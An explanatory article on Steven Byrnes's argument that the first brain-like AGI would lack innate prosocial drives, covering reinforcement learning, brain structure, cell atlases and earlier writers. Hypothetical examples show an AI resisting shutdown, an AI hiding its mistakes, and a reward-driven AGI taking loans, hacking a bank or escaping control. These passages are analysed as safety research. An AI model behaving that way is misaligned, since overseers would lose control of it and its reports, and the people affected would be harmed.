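# Would AGI built from learning systems first lack innate prosocial drives?

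## Learning systems, reward functions and innate drives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could plan and carry out long, unfamiliar projects as capable people do. Some researchers expect the first AGI to combine a powerful learning system with a few simple rewards, and to lack the inborn drives that lead most people to care about others. Whether they are right depends on how learning systems acquire motives and where human kindness comes from.

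Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, gives the fullest version of the argument in a series of posts that he began in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He writes about "brain-like AGI", a machine that would get its abilities from learning and planning methods similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one. Most of his vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

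### A small learning agent

A robot is in a corridor three squares long, with a charger just beyond the third square. Its programmer writes a rule that gives the robot 10 points for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else. That rule is the reward function. It may take up only one line of the program, but no other line makes one outcome better than another.

The points come only at the end of the trip, so the robot needs some way to tell, back on the first square, whether it is doing well. For each square it keeps an estimate of the reward still to come, with later reward counting a little less than sooner reward. These estimates make up the value function. In symbols, the value of a square s is the expected sum

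V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the move after that, and γ a discount, here 0.9. After each move from s to a new square s′, the robot shifts its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just found:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

with α, the learning rate, at 0.5. All the estimates start at zero. On the first trip only the third square changes, from 0 to 5, because only the last move brought any points. On the second trip the second square rises to 2.25 (half of 0.9 × 5) and the third to 7.5. The first square starts to move on the third trip. After many trips the estimates settle at 8.1, 9 and 10, and the robot has grounds to prefer squares that never earned it a point.

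A more capable robot also has a learned model of the world that predicts what follows from each action. The robot can use it to plan by simulating several courses of action, scoring the predicted results and carrying out the best. Suppose a narrow ledge leads from the first square to the charger in one move, but the robot falls off it one time in ten, and a fall ends the trip. If the reward function deducts 30 points for a fall, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and the robot takes the corridor, which is worth 8.1. If the programmer deletes the penalty, the ledge is worth 9 and the robot takes it, even though its model of the building and the odds of falling is the same.

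If the programmer sets every reward to zero, the estimates of future reward stay at zero and no route ranks above another. Byrnes (January 2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, writes that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of each game, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned 0.

The whole arrangement is called model-based reinforcement learning. The robot chooses a route using its learned estimate of future reward, which can be out of date or wrong. If someone moves the charger overnight, the robot will still head for the old spot in the morning.

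### A player that learns to lose

Changing only the reward function can change what a system learns to do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped and nothing else changed, training would produce an expert at losing. Deliberately losing at Othello (also known as Reversi) takes real skill, because a player who wants to end with fewer discs has to force the opponent to take more of them. Byrnes describes the result as a different game, "Anti-Reversi".

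Programmers had built players of roughly this kind some years earlier. Natsuki Edogawa's *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it* (2019) describes a program by Takuma Yoshida, who had first wanted to make the strongest player he could. He instead counted finishing with fewer discs as a success and had the program practise a million times. Four months after release, it had lost 1.29 million games and won about 4,000. Those figures somewhat overstate how good the program is at losing, since a human opponent who plays to win is helping it to lose. Yoshida also programmed it to let the opponent take the corners, so he changed more than the scoring. *Egaroucen* (2021) is a closer match to the thought experiment. Its developer modified an engine that had won a contest for strong Othello programs so that it tries to reduce its discs. The developer claims that it is the weakest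 in the world.

So a skill and its purpose can sit in separate parts of a program, and the part that sets the purpose can be tiny. Researchers have put far more effort into the skill. Byrnes guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning would spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. This matters little for Othello, because the rules already supply a score. Outside games, it is much harder to write a score that measures what its author intended.

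### The two-subsystem picture of the brain

Byrnes thinks the human brain has the same division. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2022, revised January 2026), he separates a learning subsystem, whose content starts out random or empty, from a steering subsystem, which genes largely fix in advance and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the preceding post in the series, defines the key phrase "learning from scratch". A brain region learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights and an empty flash drive both meet this definition.

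This claim is narrower than the idea of the mind as a blank slate. Genes can still fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. The teaching can also come from inside the body. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one at birth, although the bird has no instructions for producing one. A learning region works out how to sing by trial and error, and anyone would call the resulting song instinctive. Not every change in the brain counts as learning from scratch. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, which is closer to a counter than to a body of knowledge.

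Byrnes's learning side consists of the whole cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head). He counts part of the amygdala as cortex and part as striatum. The cortex and striatum make up roughly 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum another 10%. The steering side consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

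Some of the steering subsystem's work doesn't involve learning. A mouse flees from a dark shape that expands overhead because its brainstem connects a detector for such shapes directly to a circuit for running away. But the steering subsystem also trains the learner, and Byrnes thinks this largely explains why a squirrel's cortex and a human's do such different things despite running vaguely similar algorithms. In his admittedly oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status.

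The steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts. Genes can connect two circuits in the brainstem because those circuits develop in much the same place in every member of the species. The concept of debt, by contrast, forms in a person's cortex after years of experience, in neurons that nobody could have picked out beforehand, and some people never form it. No gene can specify a connection from those neurons to the circuits for displeasure. The same is true of the concept of a friend. Byrnes uses this to explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex, which learns whatever patterns turn up, and once in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure with fixed detectors that genes can connect to fixed reactions.

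Rewards must therefore become attached to concepts through experience. When a child first eats cake, circuits that respond to sugar trigger a reward. The value function ties that reward to whatever was active in the cortex at the time, including the new concept of cake. A week later, the thought of cake has some value, and a plan to visit the bakery scores well. Kindness is harder to explain this way, because the body has no receptor for a friend's good fortune. Byrnes has worked for years on how the human reward function produces compassion, and he describes his explanations so far as hypotheses that still need experimental data. A programmer who wanted a brain-like AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease would also have trouble attaching reward to the right concept, since it would lie somewhere in a huge unlabelled structure that the machine had built.

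### The dispute among neuroscientists

Neuroscientists disagree about this picture. Byrnes finds it hard to say how many would accept it, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. The clearest opposition comes from evolutionary psychologists, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, including the cortex. Byrnes refers readers to chapter 5 of Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* for a published version of this objection. Others compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has pretrained, so that it can do useful things from the start.

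If the cortex comes with inborn content, as the objection holds, its learning system is harder to separate from innate drives. Engineers building AGI might fall short of human intelligence if they copied only the learning rule. To reach it, they might also have to copy inborn content, some of it perhaps social.

Byrnes's evidence varies in strength. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over only gradually from the first year on. That fits his view, but he concedes that infant studies are easy to misread. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes also argues that a genome of under one gigabyte could hardly specify every connection of the roughly 50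 billion granule cells in the adult cerebellum, which are tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. If their fine wiring is random, the neurons that receive their output have to learn what it means. This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have a layer of such cells.

He says most of his confidence comes from having spent years explaining facts of psychology on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, without hitting a dead end. This is some evidence for the assumption, but outsiders cannot easily check it, and a sufficiently flexible theory would avoid dead ends even if it were false.

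Researchers also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. When a reader asked about this in a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes replied that it is "definitely controversial" and that much of the disagreement is about definitions. The brain does not run the algorithms in current AI papers, but animals do tend to repeat what has turned out well for them, which is close to what psychologists meant by reinforcement before computer scientists adopted the term. This looser sense seems to be enough for the argument about AGI, as long as an agent's motives trace back to some part that the agent did not learn.

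### Drives, goals, kindness and obedience

In this vocabulary, an innate drive is one component of a reward function in a brain or a machine. Aversion to pain is an innate drive. Wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal, which a person forms later from innate drives and learned knowledge. The same goal can come from different drives. One borrower may want to clear a loan because he fears losing his home and going cold, and another because she dreads disappointing her brother.

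An observer therefore cannot infer an agent's drives from its behaviour. For example, *Two subsystems* suggests that an AGI would need an innate curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing. Later, an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell could seek new information without that drive, because it would have learned that information helps. Similarly, an agent may treat people well because their welfare is rewarding in itself, or because it needs allies for the time being.

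Writers on AI safety often discuss prosocial and docile drives without distinguishing them. Byrnes, for example, sometimes lists altruism, helpfulness and docility together. A prosocial drive makes the welfare or approval of others rewarding in itself. A docile drive makes an agent inclined to accept direction and correction, and it need not involve caring about anyone.

A machine that manages a hospital ward and finds patients' recovery rewarding might lock out technicians who come to switch it off for repairs, because it predicts that some patients will do worse during the outage. This machine has a prosocial drive but no docile one. A machine whose only drive is to obey the technicians would shut down at once, but it would follow an order to withhold painkillers just as quickly. A drive for approval falls somewhere between the two, since an agent that seeks approval will often accept correction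 but can also win approval by hiding its mistakes.

Byrnes sorts possible drives into those that intelligence requires, other human drives, and anything else a programmer might invent. Human social instincts belong to the second group, so designers have a working example that scientists can study. His third group includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, which he says no one knows how to implement.

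### Where language models fit

Today's large language models match these terms only in part. In pretraining, a network with random initial weights learns to predict the next word across a huge body of mostly human writing. This is both learning from scratch and imitative learning, and it has no equivalent of the robot's 10 points. The network picks up the writers' habits along with their knowledge. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model that grades answers against written principles, or from a task, such as whether code passes its tests. These scoring rules are the nearest equivalent of a steering subsystem. The other parts correspond more loosely. Some training methods learn a separate value function and others do not, and much of the planning takes place in written reasoning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*,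 Byrnes holds that language models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, and for that reason he refuses to extrapolate from their behaviour to brain-like AGI. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives reinforcement learning more weight, arguing that it selects among the possible behaviours that pretraining supplies and is mostly responsible for making the model behave well. The commenter also notes that reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training recent models, which would bring them closer to the agents that worry Byrnes.

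## The argument and its premises

Programmers could put almost anything into the steering subsystem of an AGI. In his argument, Byrnes predicts what they will include and leave out. In *Two subsystems* he labels three groups of possible drives A, B and C.

### Categories A, B and C

Category A contains whatever the steering subsystem must do for the machine to become generally intelligent. Byrnes's main candidate is a curiosity drive. Learning agents made little progress in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare, until researchers began to reward them for finding something new. But curiosity alone might not be enough, because an agent that enjoyed only new patterns could study the shapes of clouds forever and never take an interest in people or technology. Byrnes therefore suggests a drive to pay attention to things like human activity and language. Newborn babies seem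 to have a similar drive for faces and speech. A programmer could approximate it with a human speech detector, which is easy to build with existing tools. Byrnes also suspects that the steering subsystem has to help set up the learner's architecture, though he calls his account of this vague. He puts a question mark beside every entry in his list for category A.

A machine could have a drive to pay attention to people without a drive to care about them. If it found speech interesting, it would listen closely to a cry for help, but it might not care about the person calling.

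Category B is everything else in the steering subsystem of a typical human. It includes the social instincts behind altruism, love, guilt, remorse, loyalty and the sense of fairness. It also includes jealousy, the pursuit of status, hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders. Byrnes doesn't expect each of these English words to have its own inborn circuit.

Category C covers every other drive a programmer might invent, most of them unlike anything in an animal. Byrnes's examples include drives to raise a company's bank balance, invent a better solar cell and predict stock prices. He would not be surprised if some of these drives were very good for safety, but someone would have to find them.

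### What Byrnes expects developers to do

Byrnes expects developers to install the category A drives, because their machines won't work otherwise, and to ignore category B until AGIs are already running. Developers could include the social instincts earlier only if scientists worked out exactly how those instincts operate and then convinced developers to add them. A team can build a working AGI without either step. Researchers also want publications, jobs and grants, which they win by building impressive systems. He thinks this will lead them to take the shortest route by copying the learning subsystem and adding only the drives it needs.

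To get useful work out of the machine, developers will add something from category C. Byrnes bets that a researcher building a money-making AI with reinforcement learning would include the bank balance in the reward function. This obvious approach would work at first, because a weak system can raise the balance only in ways its programmer had in mind, such as selling more goods. A more capable system with the same reward function can think of more plans. It will find that a $500,000 loan raises the balance as much as $500,000 of sales, and that breaking into the bank's website might raise it further.

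Byrnes thinks someone would be reckless enough to give an AGI such a drive. He adds that careful developers would be in trouble too, because nobody currently knows how to write a drive that would definitely keep an AGI under control.

Jeff Hawkins, who also wants to reverse-engineer the cortex, has a similar two-part picture of the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins reasons that a cortex has no goals of its own and is as harmless as a map on a table. Byrnes finds this reasonable for a cortex alone. But a machine with no goals does nothing useful, so somebody will attach a steering subsystem, and the safety of the whole machine depends on what that subsystem contains. One commenter on the post suggested that developers could avoid this by building something close to a cortex and directing it with text prompts.

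### The argument in six premises

Byrnes develops the argument over several posts. It rests on six premises:

1. Developers can make the learning subsystem generally intelligent using category A drives, and they will do this before they build in human social drives.
2. Social drives are not in category A, so a machine can be generally intelligent without them.
3. Concern for others does not arise in a machine that lacks those drives.
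4. The task rewards that developers use instead produce motives that are indifferent to people, and these motives give the AGI reasons to escape human control.
5. AGI will get its abilities from reward-driven planning, and not from imitating people.
6. Nobody will add the missing drives in time.

If all six premises are true, the first AGIs will not care about human welfare and will try to escape control as soon as they are capable enough.

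The claim that the first AGI will lack innate prosocial drives follows from just the first two premises, as long as the drives that developers invent are not prosocial. Someone could accept this claim and still expect the AGI to be safe, either because it would learn to care about people anyway or because it would have no reason to escape.

### If a premise is false

The argument would fail if developers couldn't get the learner to work without understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem in detail. In that case, by the time AGI arrived, scientists would probably know how the social drives work, and developers could include them. The argument would also fail if the first AGI were a digital copy of a particular person's brain, since the copy would have that person's drives. Finally, developers who could build the learner first might decide not to, but every capable team would have to hold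 back.

If general intelligence turned out to need social drives, companies would have to build them in to get a working product. How reassuring this would be depends on which drives were needed. For example, an AGI that needed only a drive for status would take a keen interest in people without being kind to them.

A machine with no inborn drive to care about people might still come to care about them, because people had raised it or because it had thought hard about ethics. The lack of that drive in its reward function would then do little harm, provided the machine cared about people for their own sake and not just as useful allies.

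Under the premise about task rewards, an AGI would be indifferent to people and would see something to gain from escaping. Either claim could be false on its own. An AGI that ran a shop might come to value its customers' happiness in itself, after years in which happy customers meant more profit. Or it might care about nobody and still see nothing to gain from escaping. People could keep such a machine under control, although an owner with bad intentions could still do a lot of damage with it.

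The argument does not apply if AGI instead gets its abilities from imitating people. A system that learned from human examples could pick up considerate behaviour as it picks up grammar, even if its reward function included nothing about anyone's welfare. Byrnes can set aside the helpful behaviour of today's language models only if AGI will not get its abilities from imitation, so anyone who rejects that premise should count the behaviour as evidence. A reader of *Two subsystems* proposed combining the two approaches, with a trained language model at the centre of the learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that points to concepts the model already has. The argument would apply only partly to such a machine.

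The last premise is about timing, because even if the others are true, the danger lasts only until someone supplies the missing drives. Byrnes's deadline is when somebody accidentally builds an AGI that gets out of control, and he warns that the brain's social circuitry may be too complicated to work out before then. A docile drive alone would be enough to prevent an escape.

Because the full conclusion needs all six premises, it is less secure than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. But they are not independent. For instance, if social drives are simple, developers are more likely both to include them at the start and to add them later. A low probability for the conclusion would not show that AGI is safe, since people could misuse an AGI with prosocial drives, or it could make serious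 mistakes.

### What "by default" means

When Byrnes writes that brain-like AGI will have dangerous motives "by default", he means that this will happen if AI and neuroscience researchers carry on as they do now, not that it must happen. He wrote the series partly to persuade people to change course, and he thinks knowing in advance how to program a drive for altruism or docility would be a huge help.

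The qualification makes his forecast harder to test. If a company spent years studying social drives and then built a kind AGI, Byrnes could say that the company had departed from the default. The forecast therefore depends on how much effort the default already includes. Byrnes partly addresses this by saying that developers who try in good faith to make an AGI helpful or docile may find that they don't know how. So his forecast covers some sincere attempts that come too late or fail, as well as neglect.

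### Missing drives, bad behaviour and malice

An AGI with no prosocial drives could behave well for years. The machine with the bank-balance drive would be polite to customers and honest with its owner as long as both were good for the balance. Byrnes accepts that an agent without the relevant drives might act ethically as a means to an end, but writes that this "doesn't count", because he is asking what the agent finds motivating in itself. Prosocial drives also don't guarantee good behaviour, since people with ordinary social instincts cheat and fight wars.

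The missing drives would not make a machine hate people either. The Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would resent their low status and rebel. It thought a conflict over scarce resources more plausible, since humans need those resources to survive. Resentment is a product of social instincts, and an AGI without the social instincts in category B would have nothing to make humiliation unpleasant or revenge satisfying. It would harm people as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

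The common comparison between an AGI without innate prosocial drives and a human sociopath is only approximate. Byrnes uses it, but he thinks sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. Such an AGI might take no interest in people beyond what its task and its curiosity required.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of the argument are much older than Byrnes's series. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one that would replace it, and he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

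In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence often drop the proviso. In that sentence, Good asked for docility rather than concern about people, and he didn't explain how designers would achieve it. He also thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but his theory dealt with how the brain represents and recalls meaning. In Byrnes's terms, that is mostly research on the learning subsystem.

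In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain, with "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying it faithfully. A good enough emulation would keep the person's desires and personality. But Bostrom expected that work towards emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a person. He considered this a bad route because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they were building. He doesn't discuss social drives in the article, but his prediction supports Byrnes's first premise, because developers who borrow only some of the brain's principles could easily leave those drives out.

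A commenter in the online discussion *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* restated the contrast between categories A and B. The commenter thought curiosity and a desire for control looked simple to specify, but knew of no realistic proposal for building altruism into an AGI based on machine learning.

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who was trying to build AGI, began with a similar picture but came to the opposite view. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he separated an AI's intelligence from its motivational system, with curiosity as the default drive. He imagined an AI that examines its own blueprint and finds curiosity but no compassion. It realises it could make itself enjoy anything. Some choices, including staying amoral, would risk the destruction of all sentient life, while adding a compassion module would guard against this. Loosemore thought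 the AI would be slightly inclined, but not bound, to choose compassion.

If he is right, concern for others can arise without a social drive, but his supporting example is weak. He sometimes shouts at his son, regrets it and wishes he could switch off his anger for good. He says this wish comes from self-knowledge alone, but his regret could just as easily come from love for his son, and the imagined AI has no equivalent of that love.

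Six years later, Loosemore (2011) made a simpler case in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. He wrote that evolution gave people selfish and aggressive motives as well as empathic ones, and that an AGI would not need the nasty ones. If designers left them out, the result would be an "altruistic saint". He expected it to remain one because its many motives would reinforce each other. The machine would reject new ideas that conflicted with those motives and would preserve them if it ever redesigned itself. He thought random damage would be very unlikely to turn it violent.

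Loosemore starts with the full set of human motives and removes some, while Byrnes starts with none and asks which ones developers will know how to add. To keep empathy while removing aggression, designers would need a working version of empathy, and in 2011 Loosemore assumes they would have one. Even if he is right that a benevolent machine would stay benevolent, his argument might not help developers build one.

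Loosemore later attacked predictions of dangerous AI, such as the claim in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably act "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) objects that such predictions depend on a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible. It argues that a truly intelligent machine would know that it can make mistakes, so it would take its programmers seriously if they protested that it had misunderstood its goal. This is a fair objection to stories in which an AI drugs everyone because it misreads an instruction to make people happy. It has less force against Byrnes's example, because the machine with the bank-balance drive could know that its programmer wanted honest profits and still have no drive that made the programmer's wishes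 matter to it.

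## Whether developers would build the learner first and social drives last

Byrnes's first premise is a forecast that teams will get the learning subsystem working with a few category A drives, and that the drives behind human kindness will come later, if at all. He could be wrong if the learner is harder to copy than he thinks, or if developers have a good reason to work on drives early.

### Copying the learner

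Copying a trained neural network by examining it would be very hard. An image-recognition network may have many thousands of artificial neurons, each responding to a peculiar mix of textures and shapes. A fairly short training procedure, rather than an engineer, produced those neurons by repeatedly adjusting each connection in whatever direction reduced the network's errors. Anyone who knows the procedure can train a new network without understanding the old one.

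Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum allow the same shortcut. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he compares knowing enough to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Fully understanding the brain would be like also knowing what every part of the trained network does and the physics of the chips.

The shortcut saves the most work if one learning rule operates throughout the cortex, an idea neuroscientists call cortical uniformity. In an adult, one part of the cortex handles vision, another speech and another movement planning. A single learning algorithm could produce all of these abilities from different inputs and training signals, much as one kind of neural network can learn to generate text, images or robot commands. A researcher who worked out one patch of cortex in detail would then be well on the way to understanding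 the rest.

Most regions of the cortex have six layers of cells but some have three, and the layers differ in thickness, wiring and the shapes of their neurons. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes treats these differences as settings of one algorithm and points out that the three-layer and six-layer regions grade into each other. An engineer can gradually shrink one component of a neural network to nothing and still have a network that learns at every stage, but two unrelated algorithms would have no such series of useful intermediates between them. The gradation therefore suggests a single algorithm, although anatomy could vary smoothly while the computation did not.

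Cell types give some independent support to the idea that the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cerebral cortex, has a common plan with local adjustments. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas of the human neocortex and found many shared cell types, in proportions that shift gradually from the front of the brain to the back. The primary visual cortex stood out, with some types of its own in the layer that receives visual input. These findings suggest a common set of components, but the same components could still form different circuits.

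Byrnes says his case doesn't require the human cortex to be strictly uniform. Anatomists have distinguished 180 areas of it, but he suggests that builders could copy many of the settings from published neuroscience without knowing why they evolved. They could also leave some out, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and people have held down jobs without a cerebellum. He says the core algorithm is probably simple, because people invented quantum mechanics. A learner that relies on very general regularities, such as things being made of other things, might get that far, but a collection of special tricks for ancestral life seems less likely to.

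A simple algorithm can still be hard to discover. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in many layers contributed to an error. Byrnes accepts that neurons cannot do exactly this, and researchers have proposed many substitutes. He says that reverse-engineering the learner might take five years or a hundred. But the premise concerns only the order in which the parts are built, and builders could also succeed with a learning rule the brain does not use.

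### Copying the steering subsystem

The steering subsystem offers no comparable shortcut. *Two subsystems* compares its contents to business logic, the parts of a program that meet specific practical requirements. Its invented example is tax software that attaches two extra forms for California and Texas, and another if a ledger reaches $500,000. The genome needs similar rules for which muscles to contract when vomiting, when to raise goosebumps and how to respond to hunger, which includes making food more rewarding and reducing fertility. Working out the rule for goosebumps would not help an engineer work out the rule for hunger.

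However, someone who wanted an AGI with human kindness would not have to copy unrelated circuits, such as those that produce goosebumps. Compassion and guilt may depend on a small fraction of the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the job may be simpler than copying both regions in full. The hard part is finding the relevant circuits and learning how they respond to concepts in the cortex that no gene can identify in advance.

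Builders who only want a capable machine need even less. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get the category A drives right after a couple of tries, though he says they might also prove very hard. One reader of *Two subsystems* wondered whether curiosity comes from the way the cortex and its neighbours are organised rather than from a separate drive. Byrnes replied that the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary for connections between the two subsystems, although the examples he knew fitted better with the brainstem and hypothalamus. If the reader is right, builders who copied the learner would get curiosity too.

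### Brain volume across species

Byrnes also compares species. The telencephalon is the part of the brain that contains the cortex and striatum, and its share of brain volume varies a great deal:

| Animal | Telencephalon as share of brain volume | Telencephalon for each unit of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzees | 79% | 3.8 |
| Certain parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chickens | 51% | 1.0 |
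| Crocodiles | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frogs | 22% | 0.3 |

The percentages are Byrnes's, and the last column follows from them. He concludes that recognisably intelligent and flexible behaviour needs a much larger learning subsystem. If so, developers who already have a small working learner might get much of the way to AGI by making it bigger, which AI companies are good at.

These figures are weaker evidence about difficulty than about scale, because they don't measure how intricate the remaining 13% of a human brain is. The telencephalon also only roughly matches the learning subsystem, since it leaves out the cerebellum and includes the pallidum, parts of which Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem. Shares of volume also don't reflect a brain's absolute size or number of neurons. The parrots, for example, come within two percentage points of the chimpanzees despite having far smaller brains.

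### What the cell atlases counted

In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who leads the research non-profit Convergent Research, predicts that most of the brain's specialized complexity is in the steering subsystem, which teaches the learner. He reasons that evolution could build a learner from a generic, somewhat random scaffold and a learning algorithm, but that a teacher needs far more specific information because each species has different things to learn.

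Recently published brain-wide catalogues of cells bear on this. To make them, scientists separate a brain into individual cells or nuclei, measure which genes are active in each, and use a computer to group those with similar patterns of gene activity. Each group, or cluster, is a candidate cell type.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted about four million mouse brain cells into 5,322 clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and related structures had only an intermediate number, although they take up at least four times the volume of any other major division and the researchers sampled far more cells from them. Marblestone relies on a second mouse atlas, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), which sorted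 4.4 million nuclei from 92 locations into 4,998 clusters. Cell diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the lower brainstem.

The human brain shows a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* groups more than three million nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity among midbrain and hindbrain neurons. Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the study, said in Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that her team was a bit surprised, and that the result probably reflects the brainstem's complexity. A later project, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, found 452 clusters, including non-neuronal cells, in the hypothalamus alone, which is about the size of an almond.

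So the cell-type counts match Marblestone's prediction, but they fit other explanations too. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain handle survival functions such as feeding and reproduction. These parts are ancient and have changed little, so they have kept many dedicated cell types. A circuit dedicated to body temperature, for example, would add to the count without helping the cortex learn.

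The comparison also depends on how researchers count cell types. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble each other closely, while those in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum are fewer but more distinct. They also found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many of the small structures of the brainstem and hypothalamus, so one patch of cortex could contain more kinds of cell than one of those structures. Langlieb and colleagues instead counted the types needed to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each small structure, and found the highest numbers in the midbrain. Since a single patch of cortex isn't especially simple, the cortex may be easier to copy mainly because its patches resemble one another.

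Yao and colleagues warn that a cluster is not always a real cell type. They also lost fragile cells while preparing their samples, so their atlas may be missing types from the midbrain and hindbrain. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* covers one family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex, where the number of proposed types has doubled or tripled from one study to the next. An early survey had three types, and a later one had six in the visual cortex alone.

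For someone hoping to build a compassionate machine, the most serious limitation is that an atlas of this kind lists cell types without showing how they are connected or which ones make a friend's distress unpleasant. A circuit with fifty cell types might do something simple that an engineer could reproduce in a few lines of code. The atlases make it more believable that evolution put a lot of specific design into the steering subsystem, but they don't show how many years it would take to work out its social drives.

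### Do researchers neglect reward functions?

Marblestone thinks that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while the choice of training signals remains "deeply underexplored". Byrnes predicts this order of work and attributes it to lopsided effort. He guesses that reinforcement learning textbooks spend only a few paragraphs on the reward function. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, roughly fits that guess. It has more than 500 pages and discusses how to design reward signals in one short section of the final chapter.

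In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes makes a similar complaint about NeuroAI, the research that connects neuroscience with AI. He says almost nobody in the field cares about the brain's own reward function, and that they instead study how rewards change the learner. This claim is sweeping, and it would be false of neuroscience as a whole. Marblestone cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead an animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that help control mating. But most of the scientists who study social drives are not trying to build AGI.

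Even so, Marblestone's view could undermine the premise that developers would leave social drives until last. If training signals are the main thing AI researchers still have to learn from the brain, better signals might make machines more capable. Developers would then have a selfish reason to study the steering subsystem before AGI arrives. They would probably start with the signals that speed up learning, which might or might not include the ones behind kindness.

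### What the builders have worked on

Several groups are now pursuing agents that learn from experience, or AI that borrows from the brain. Their published designs and early results suggest where the effort has gone, but don't provide timetables.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has founded a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay on the "era of experience", he and Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They suggested that rewards could come from measurements in the world, such as a user's heart rate or hours of sleep for a fitness agent, and outlined how user feedback might adjust the reward. The essay does analyze reward functions, although Byrnes calls the analysis cursory and flawed.

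Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now has a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. His 2022 blueprint for an autonomous machine includes an "intrinsic cost" module, fixed in advance by the designer, that scores how uncomfortable the machine's situation is. The design therefore had a place for innate drives from the beginning, in a module that closely resembles a steering subsystem. But most of the visible engineering went into the learner, since the systems LeCun and his colleagues at Meta went on to build mostly learn to predict images and video.

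The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's work on the cortex, fits Byrnes's forecast best. It is developing Monty, an open-source system made of repeated modules modelled on columns of cortical cells. Monty's early published tests involved recognising household objects and their orientation by moving a sensor over them, a task in which social drives would play no role.

At least one funder of work on the learner has also paid someone to think about drives in advance. The Astera Institute, a California non-profit, has funded brain-inspired AI research and supported Byrnes as a research fellow.

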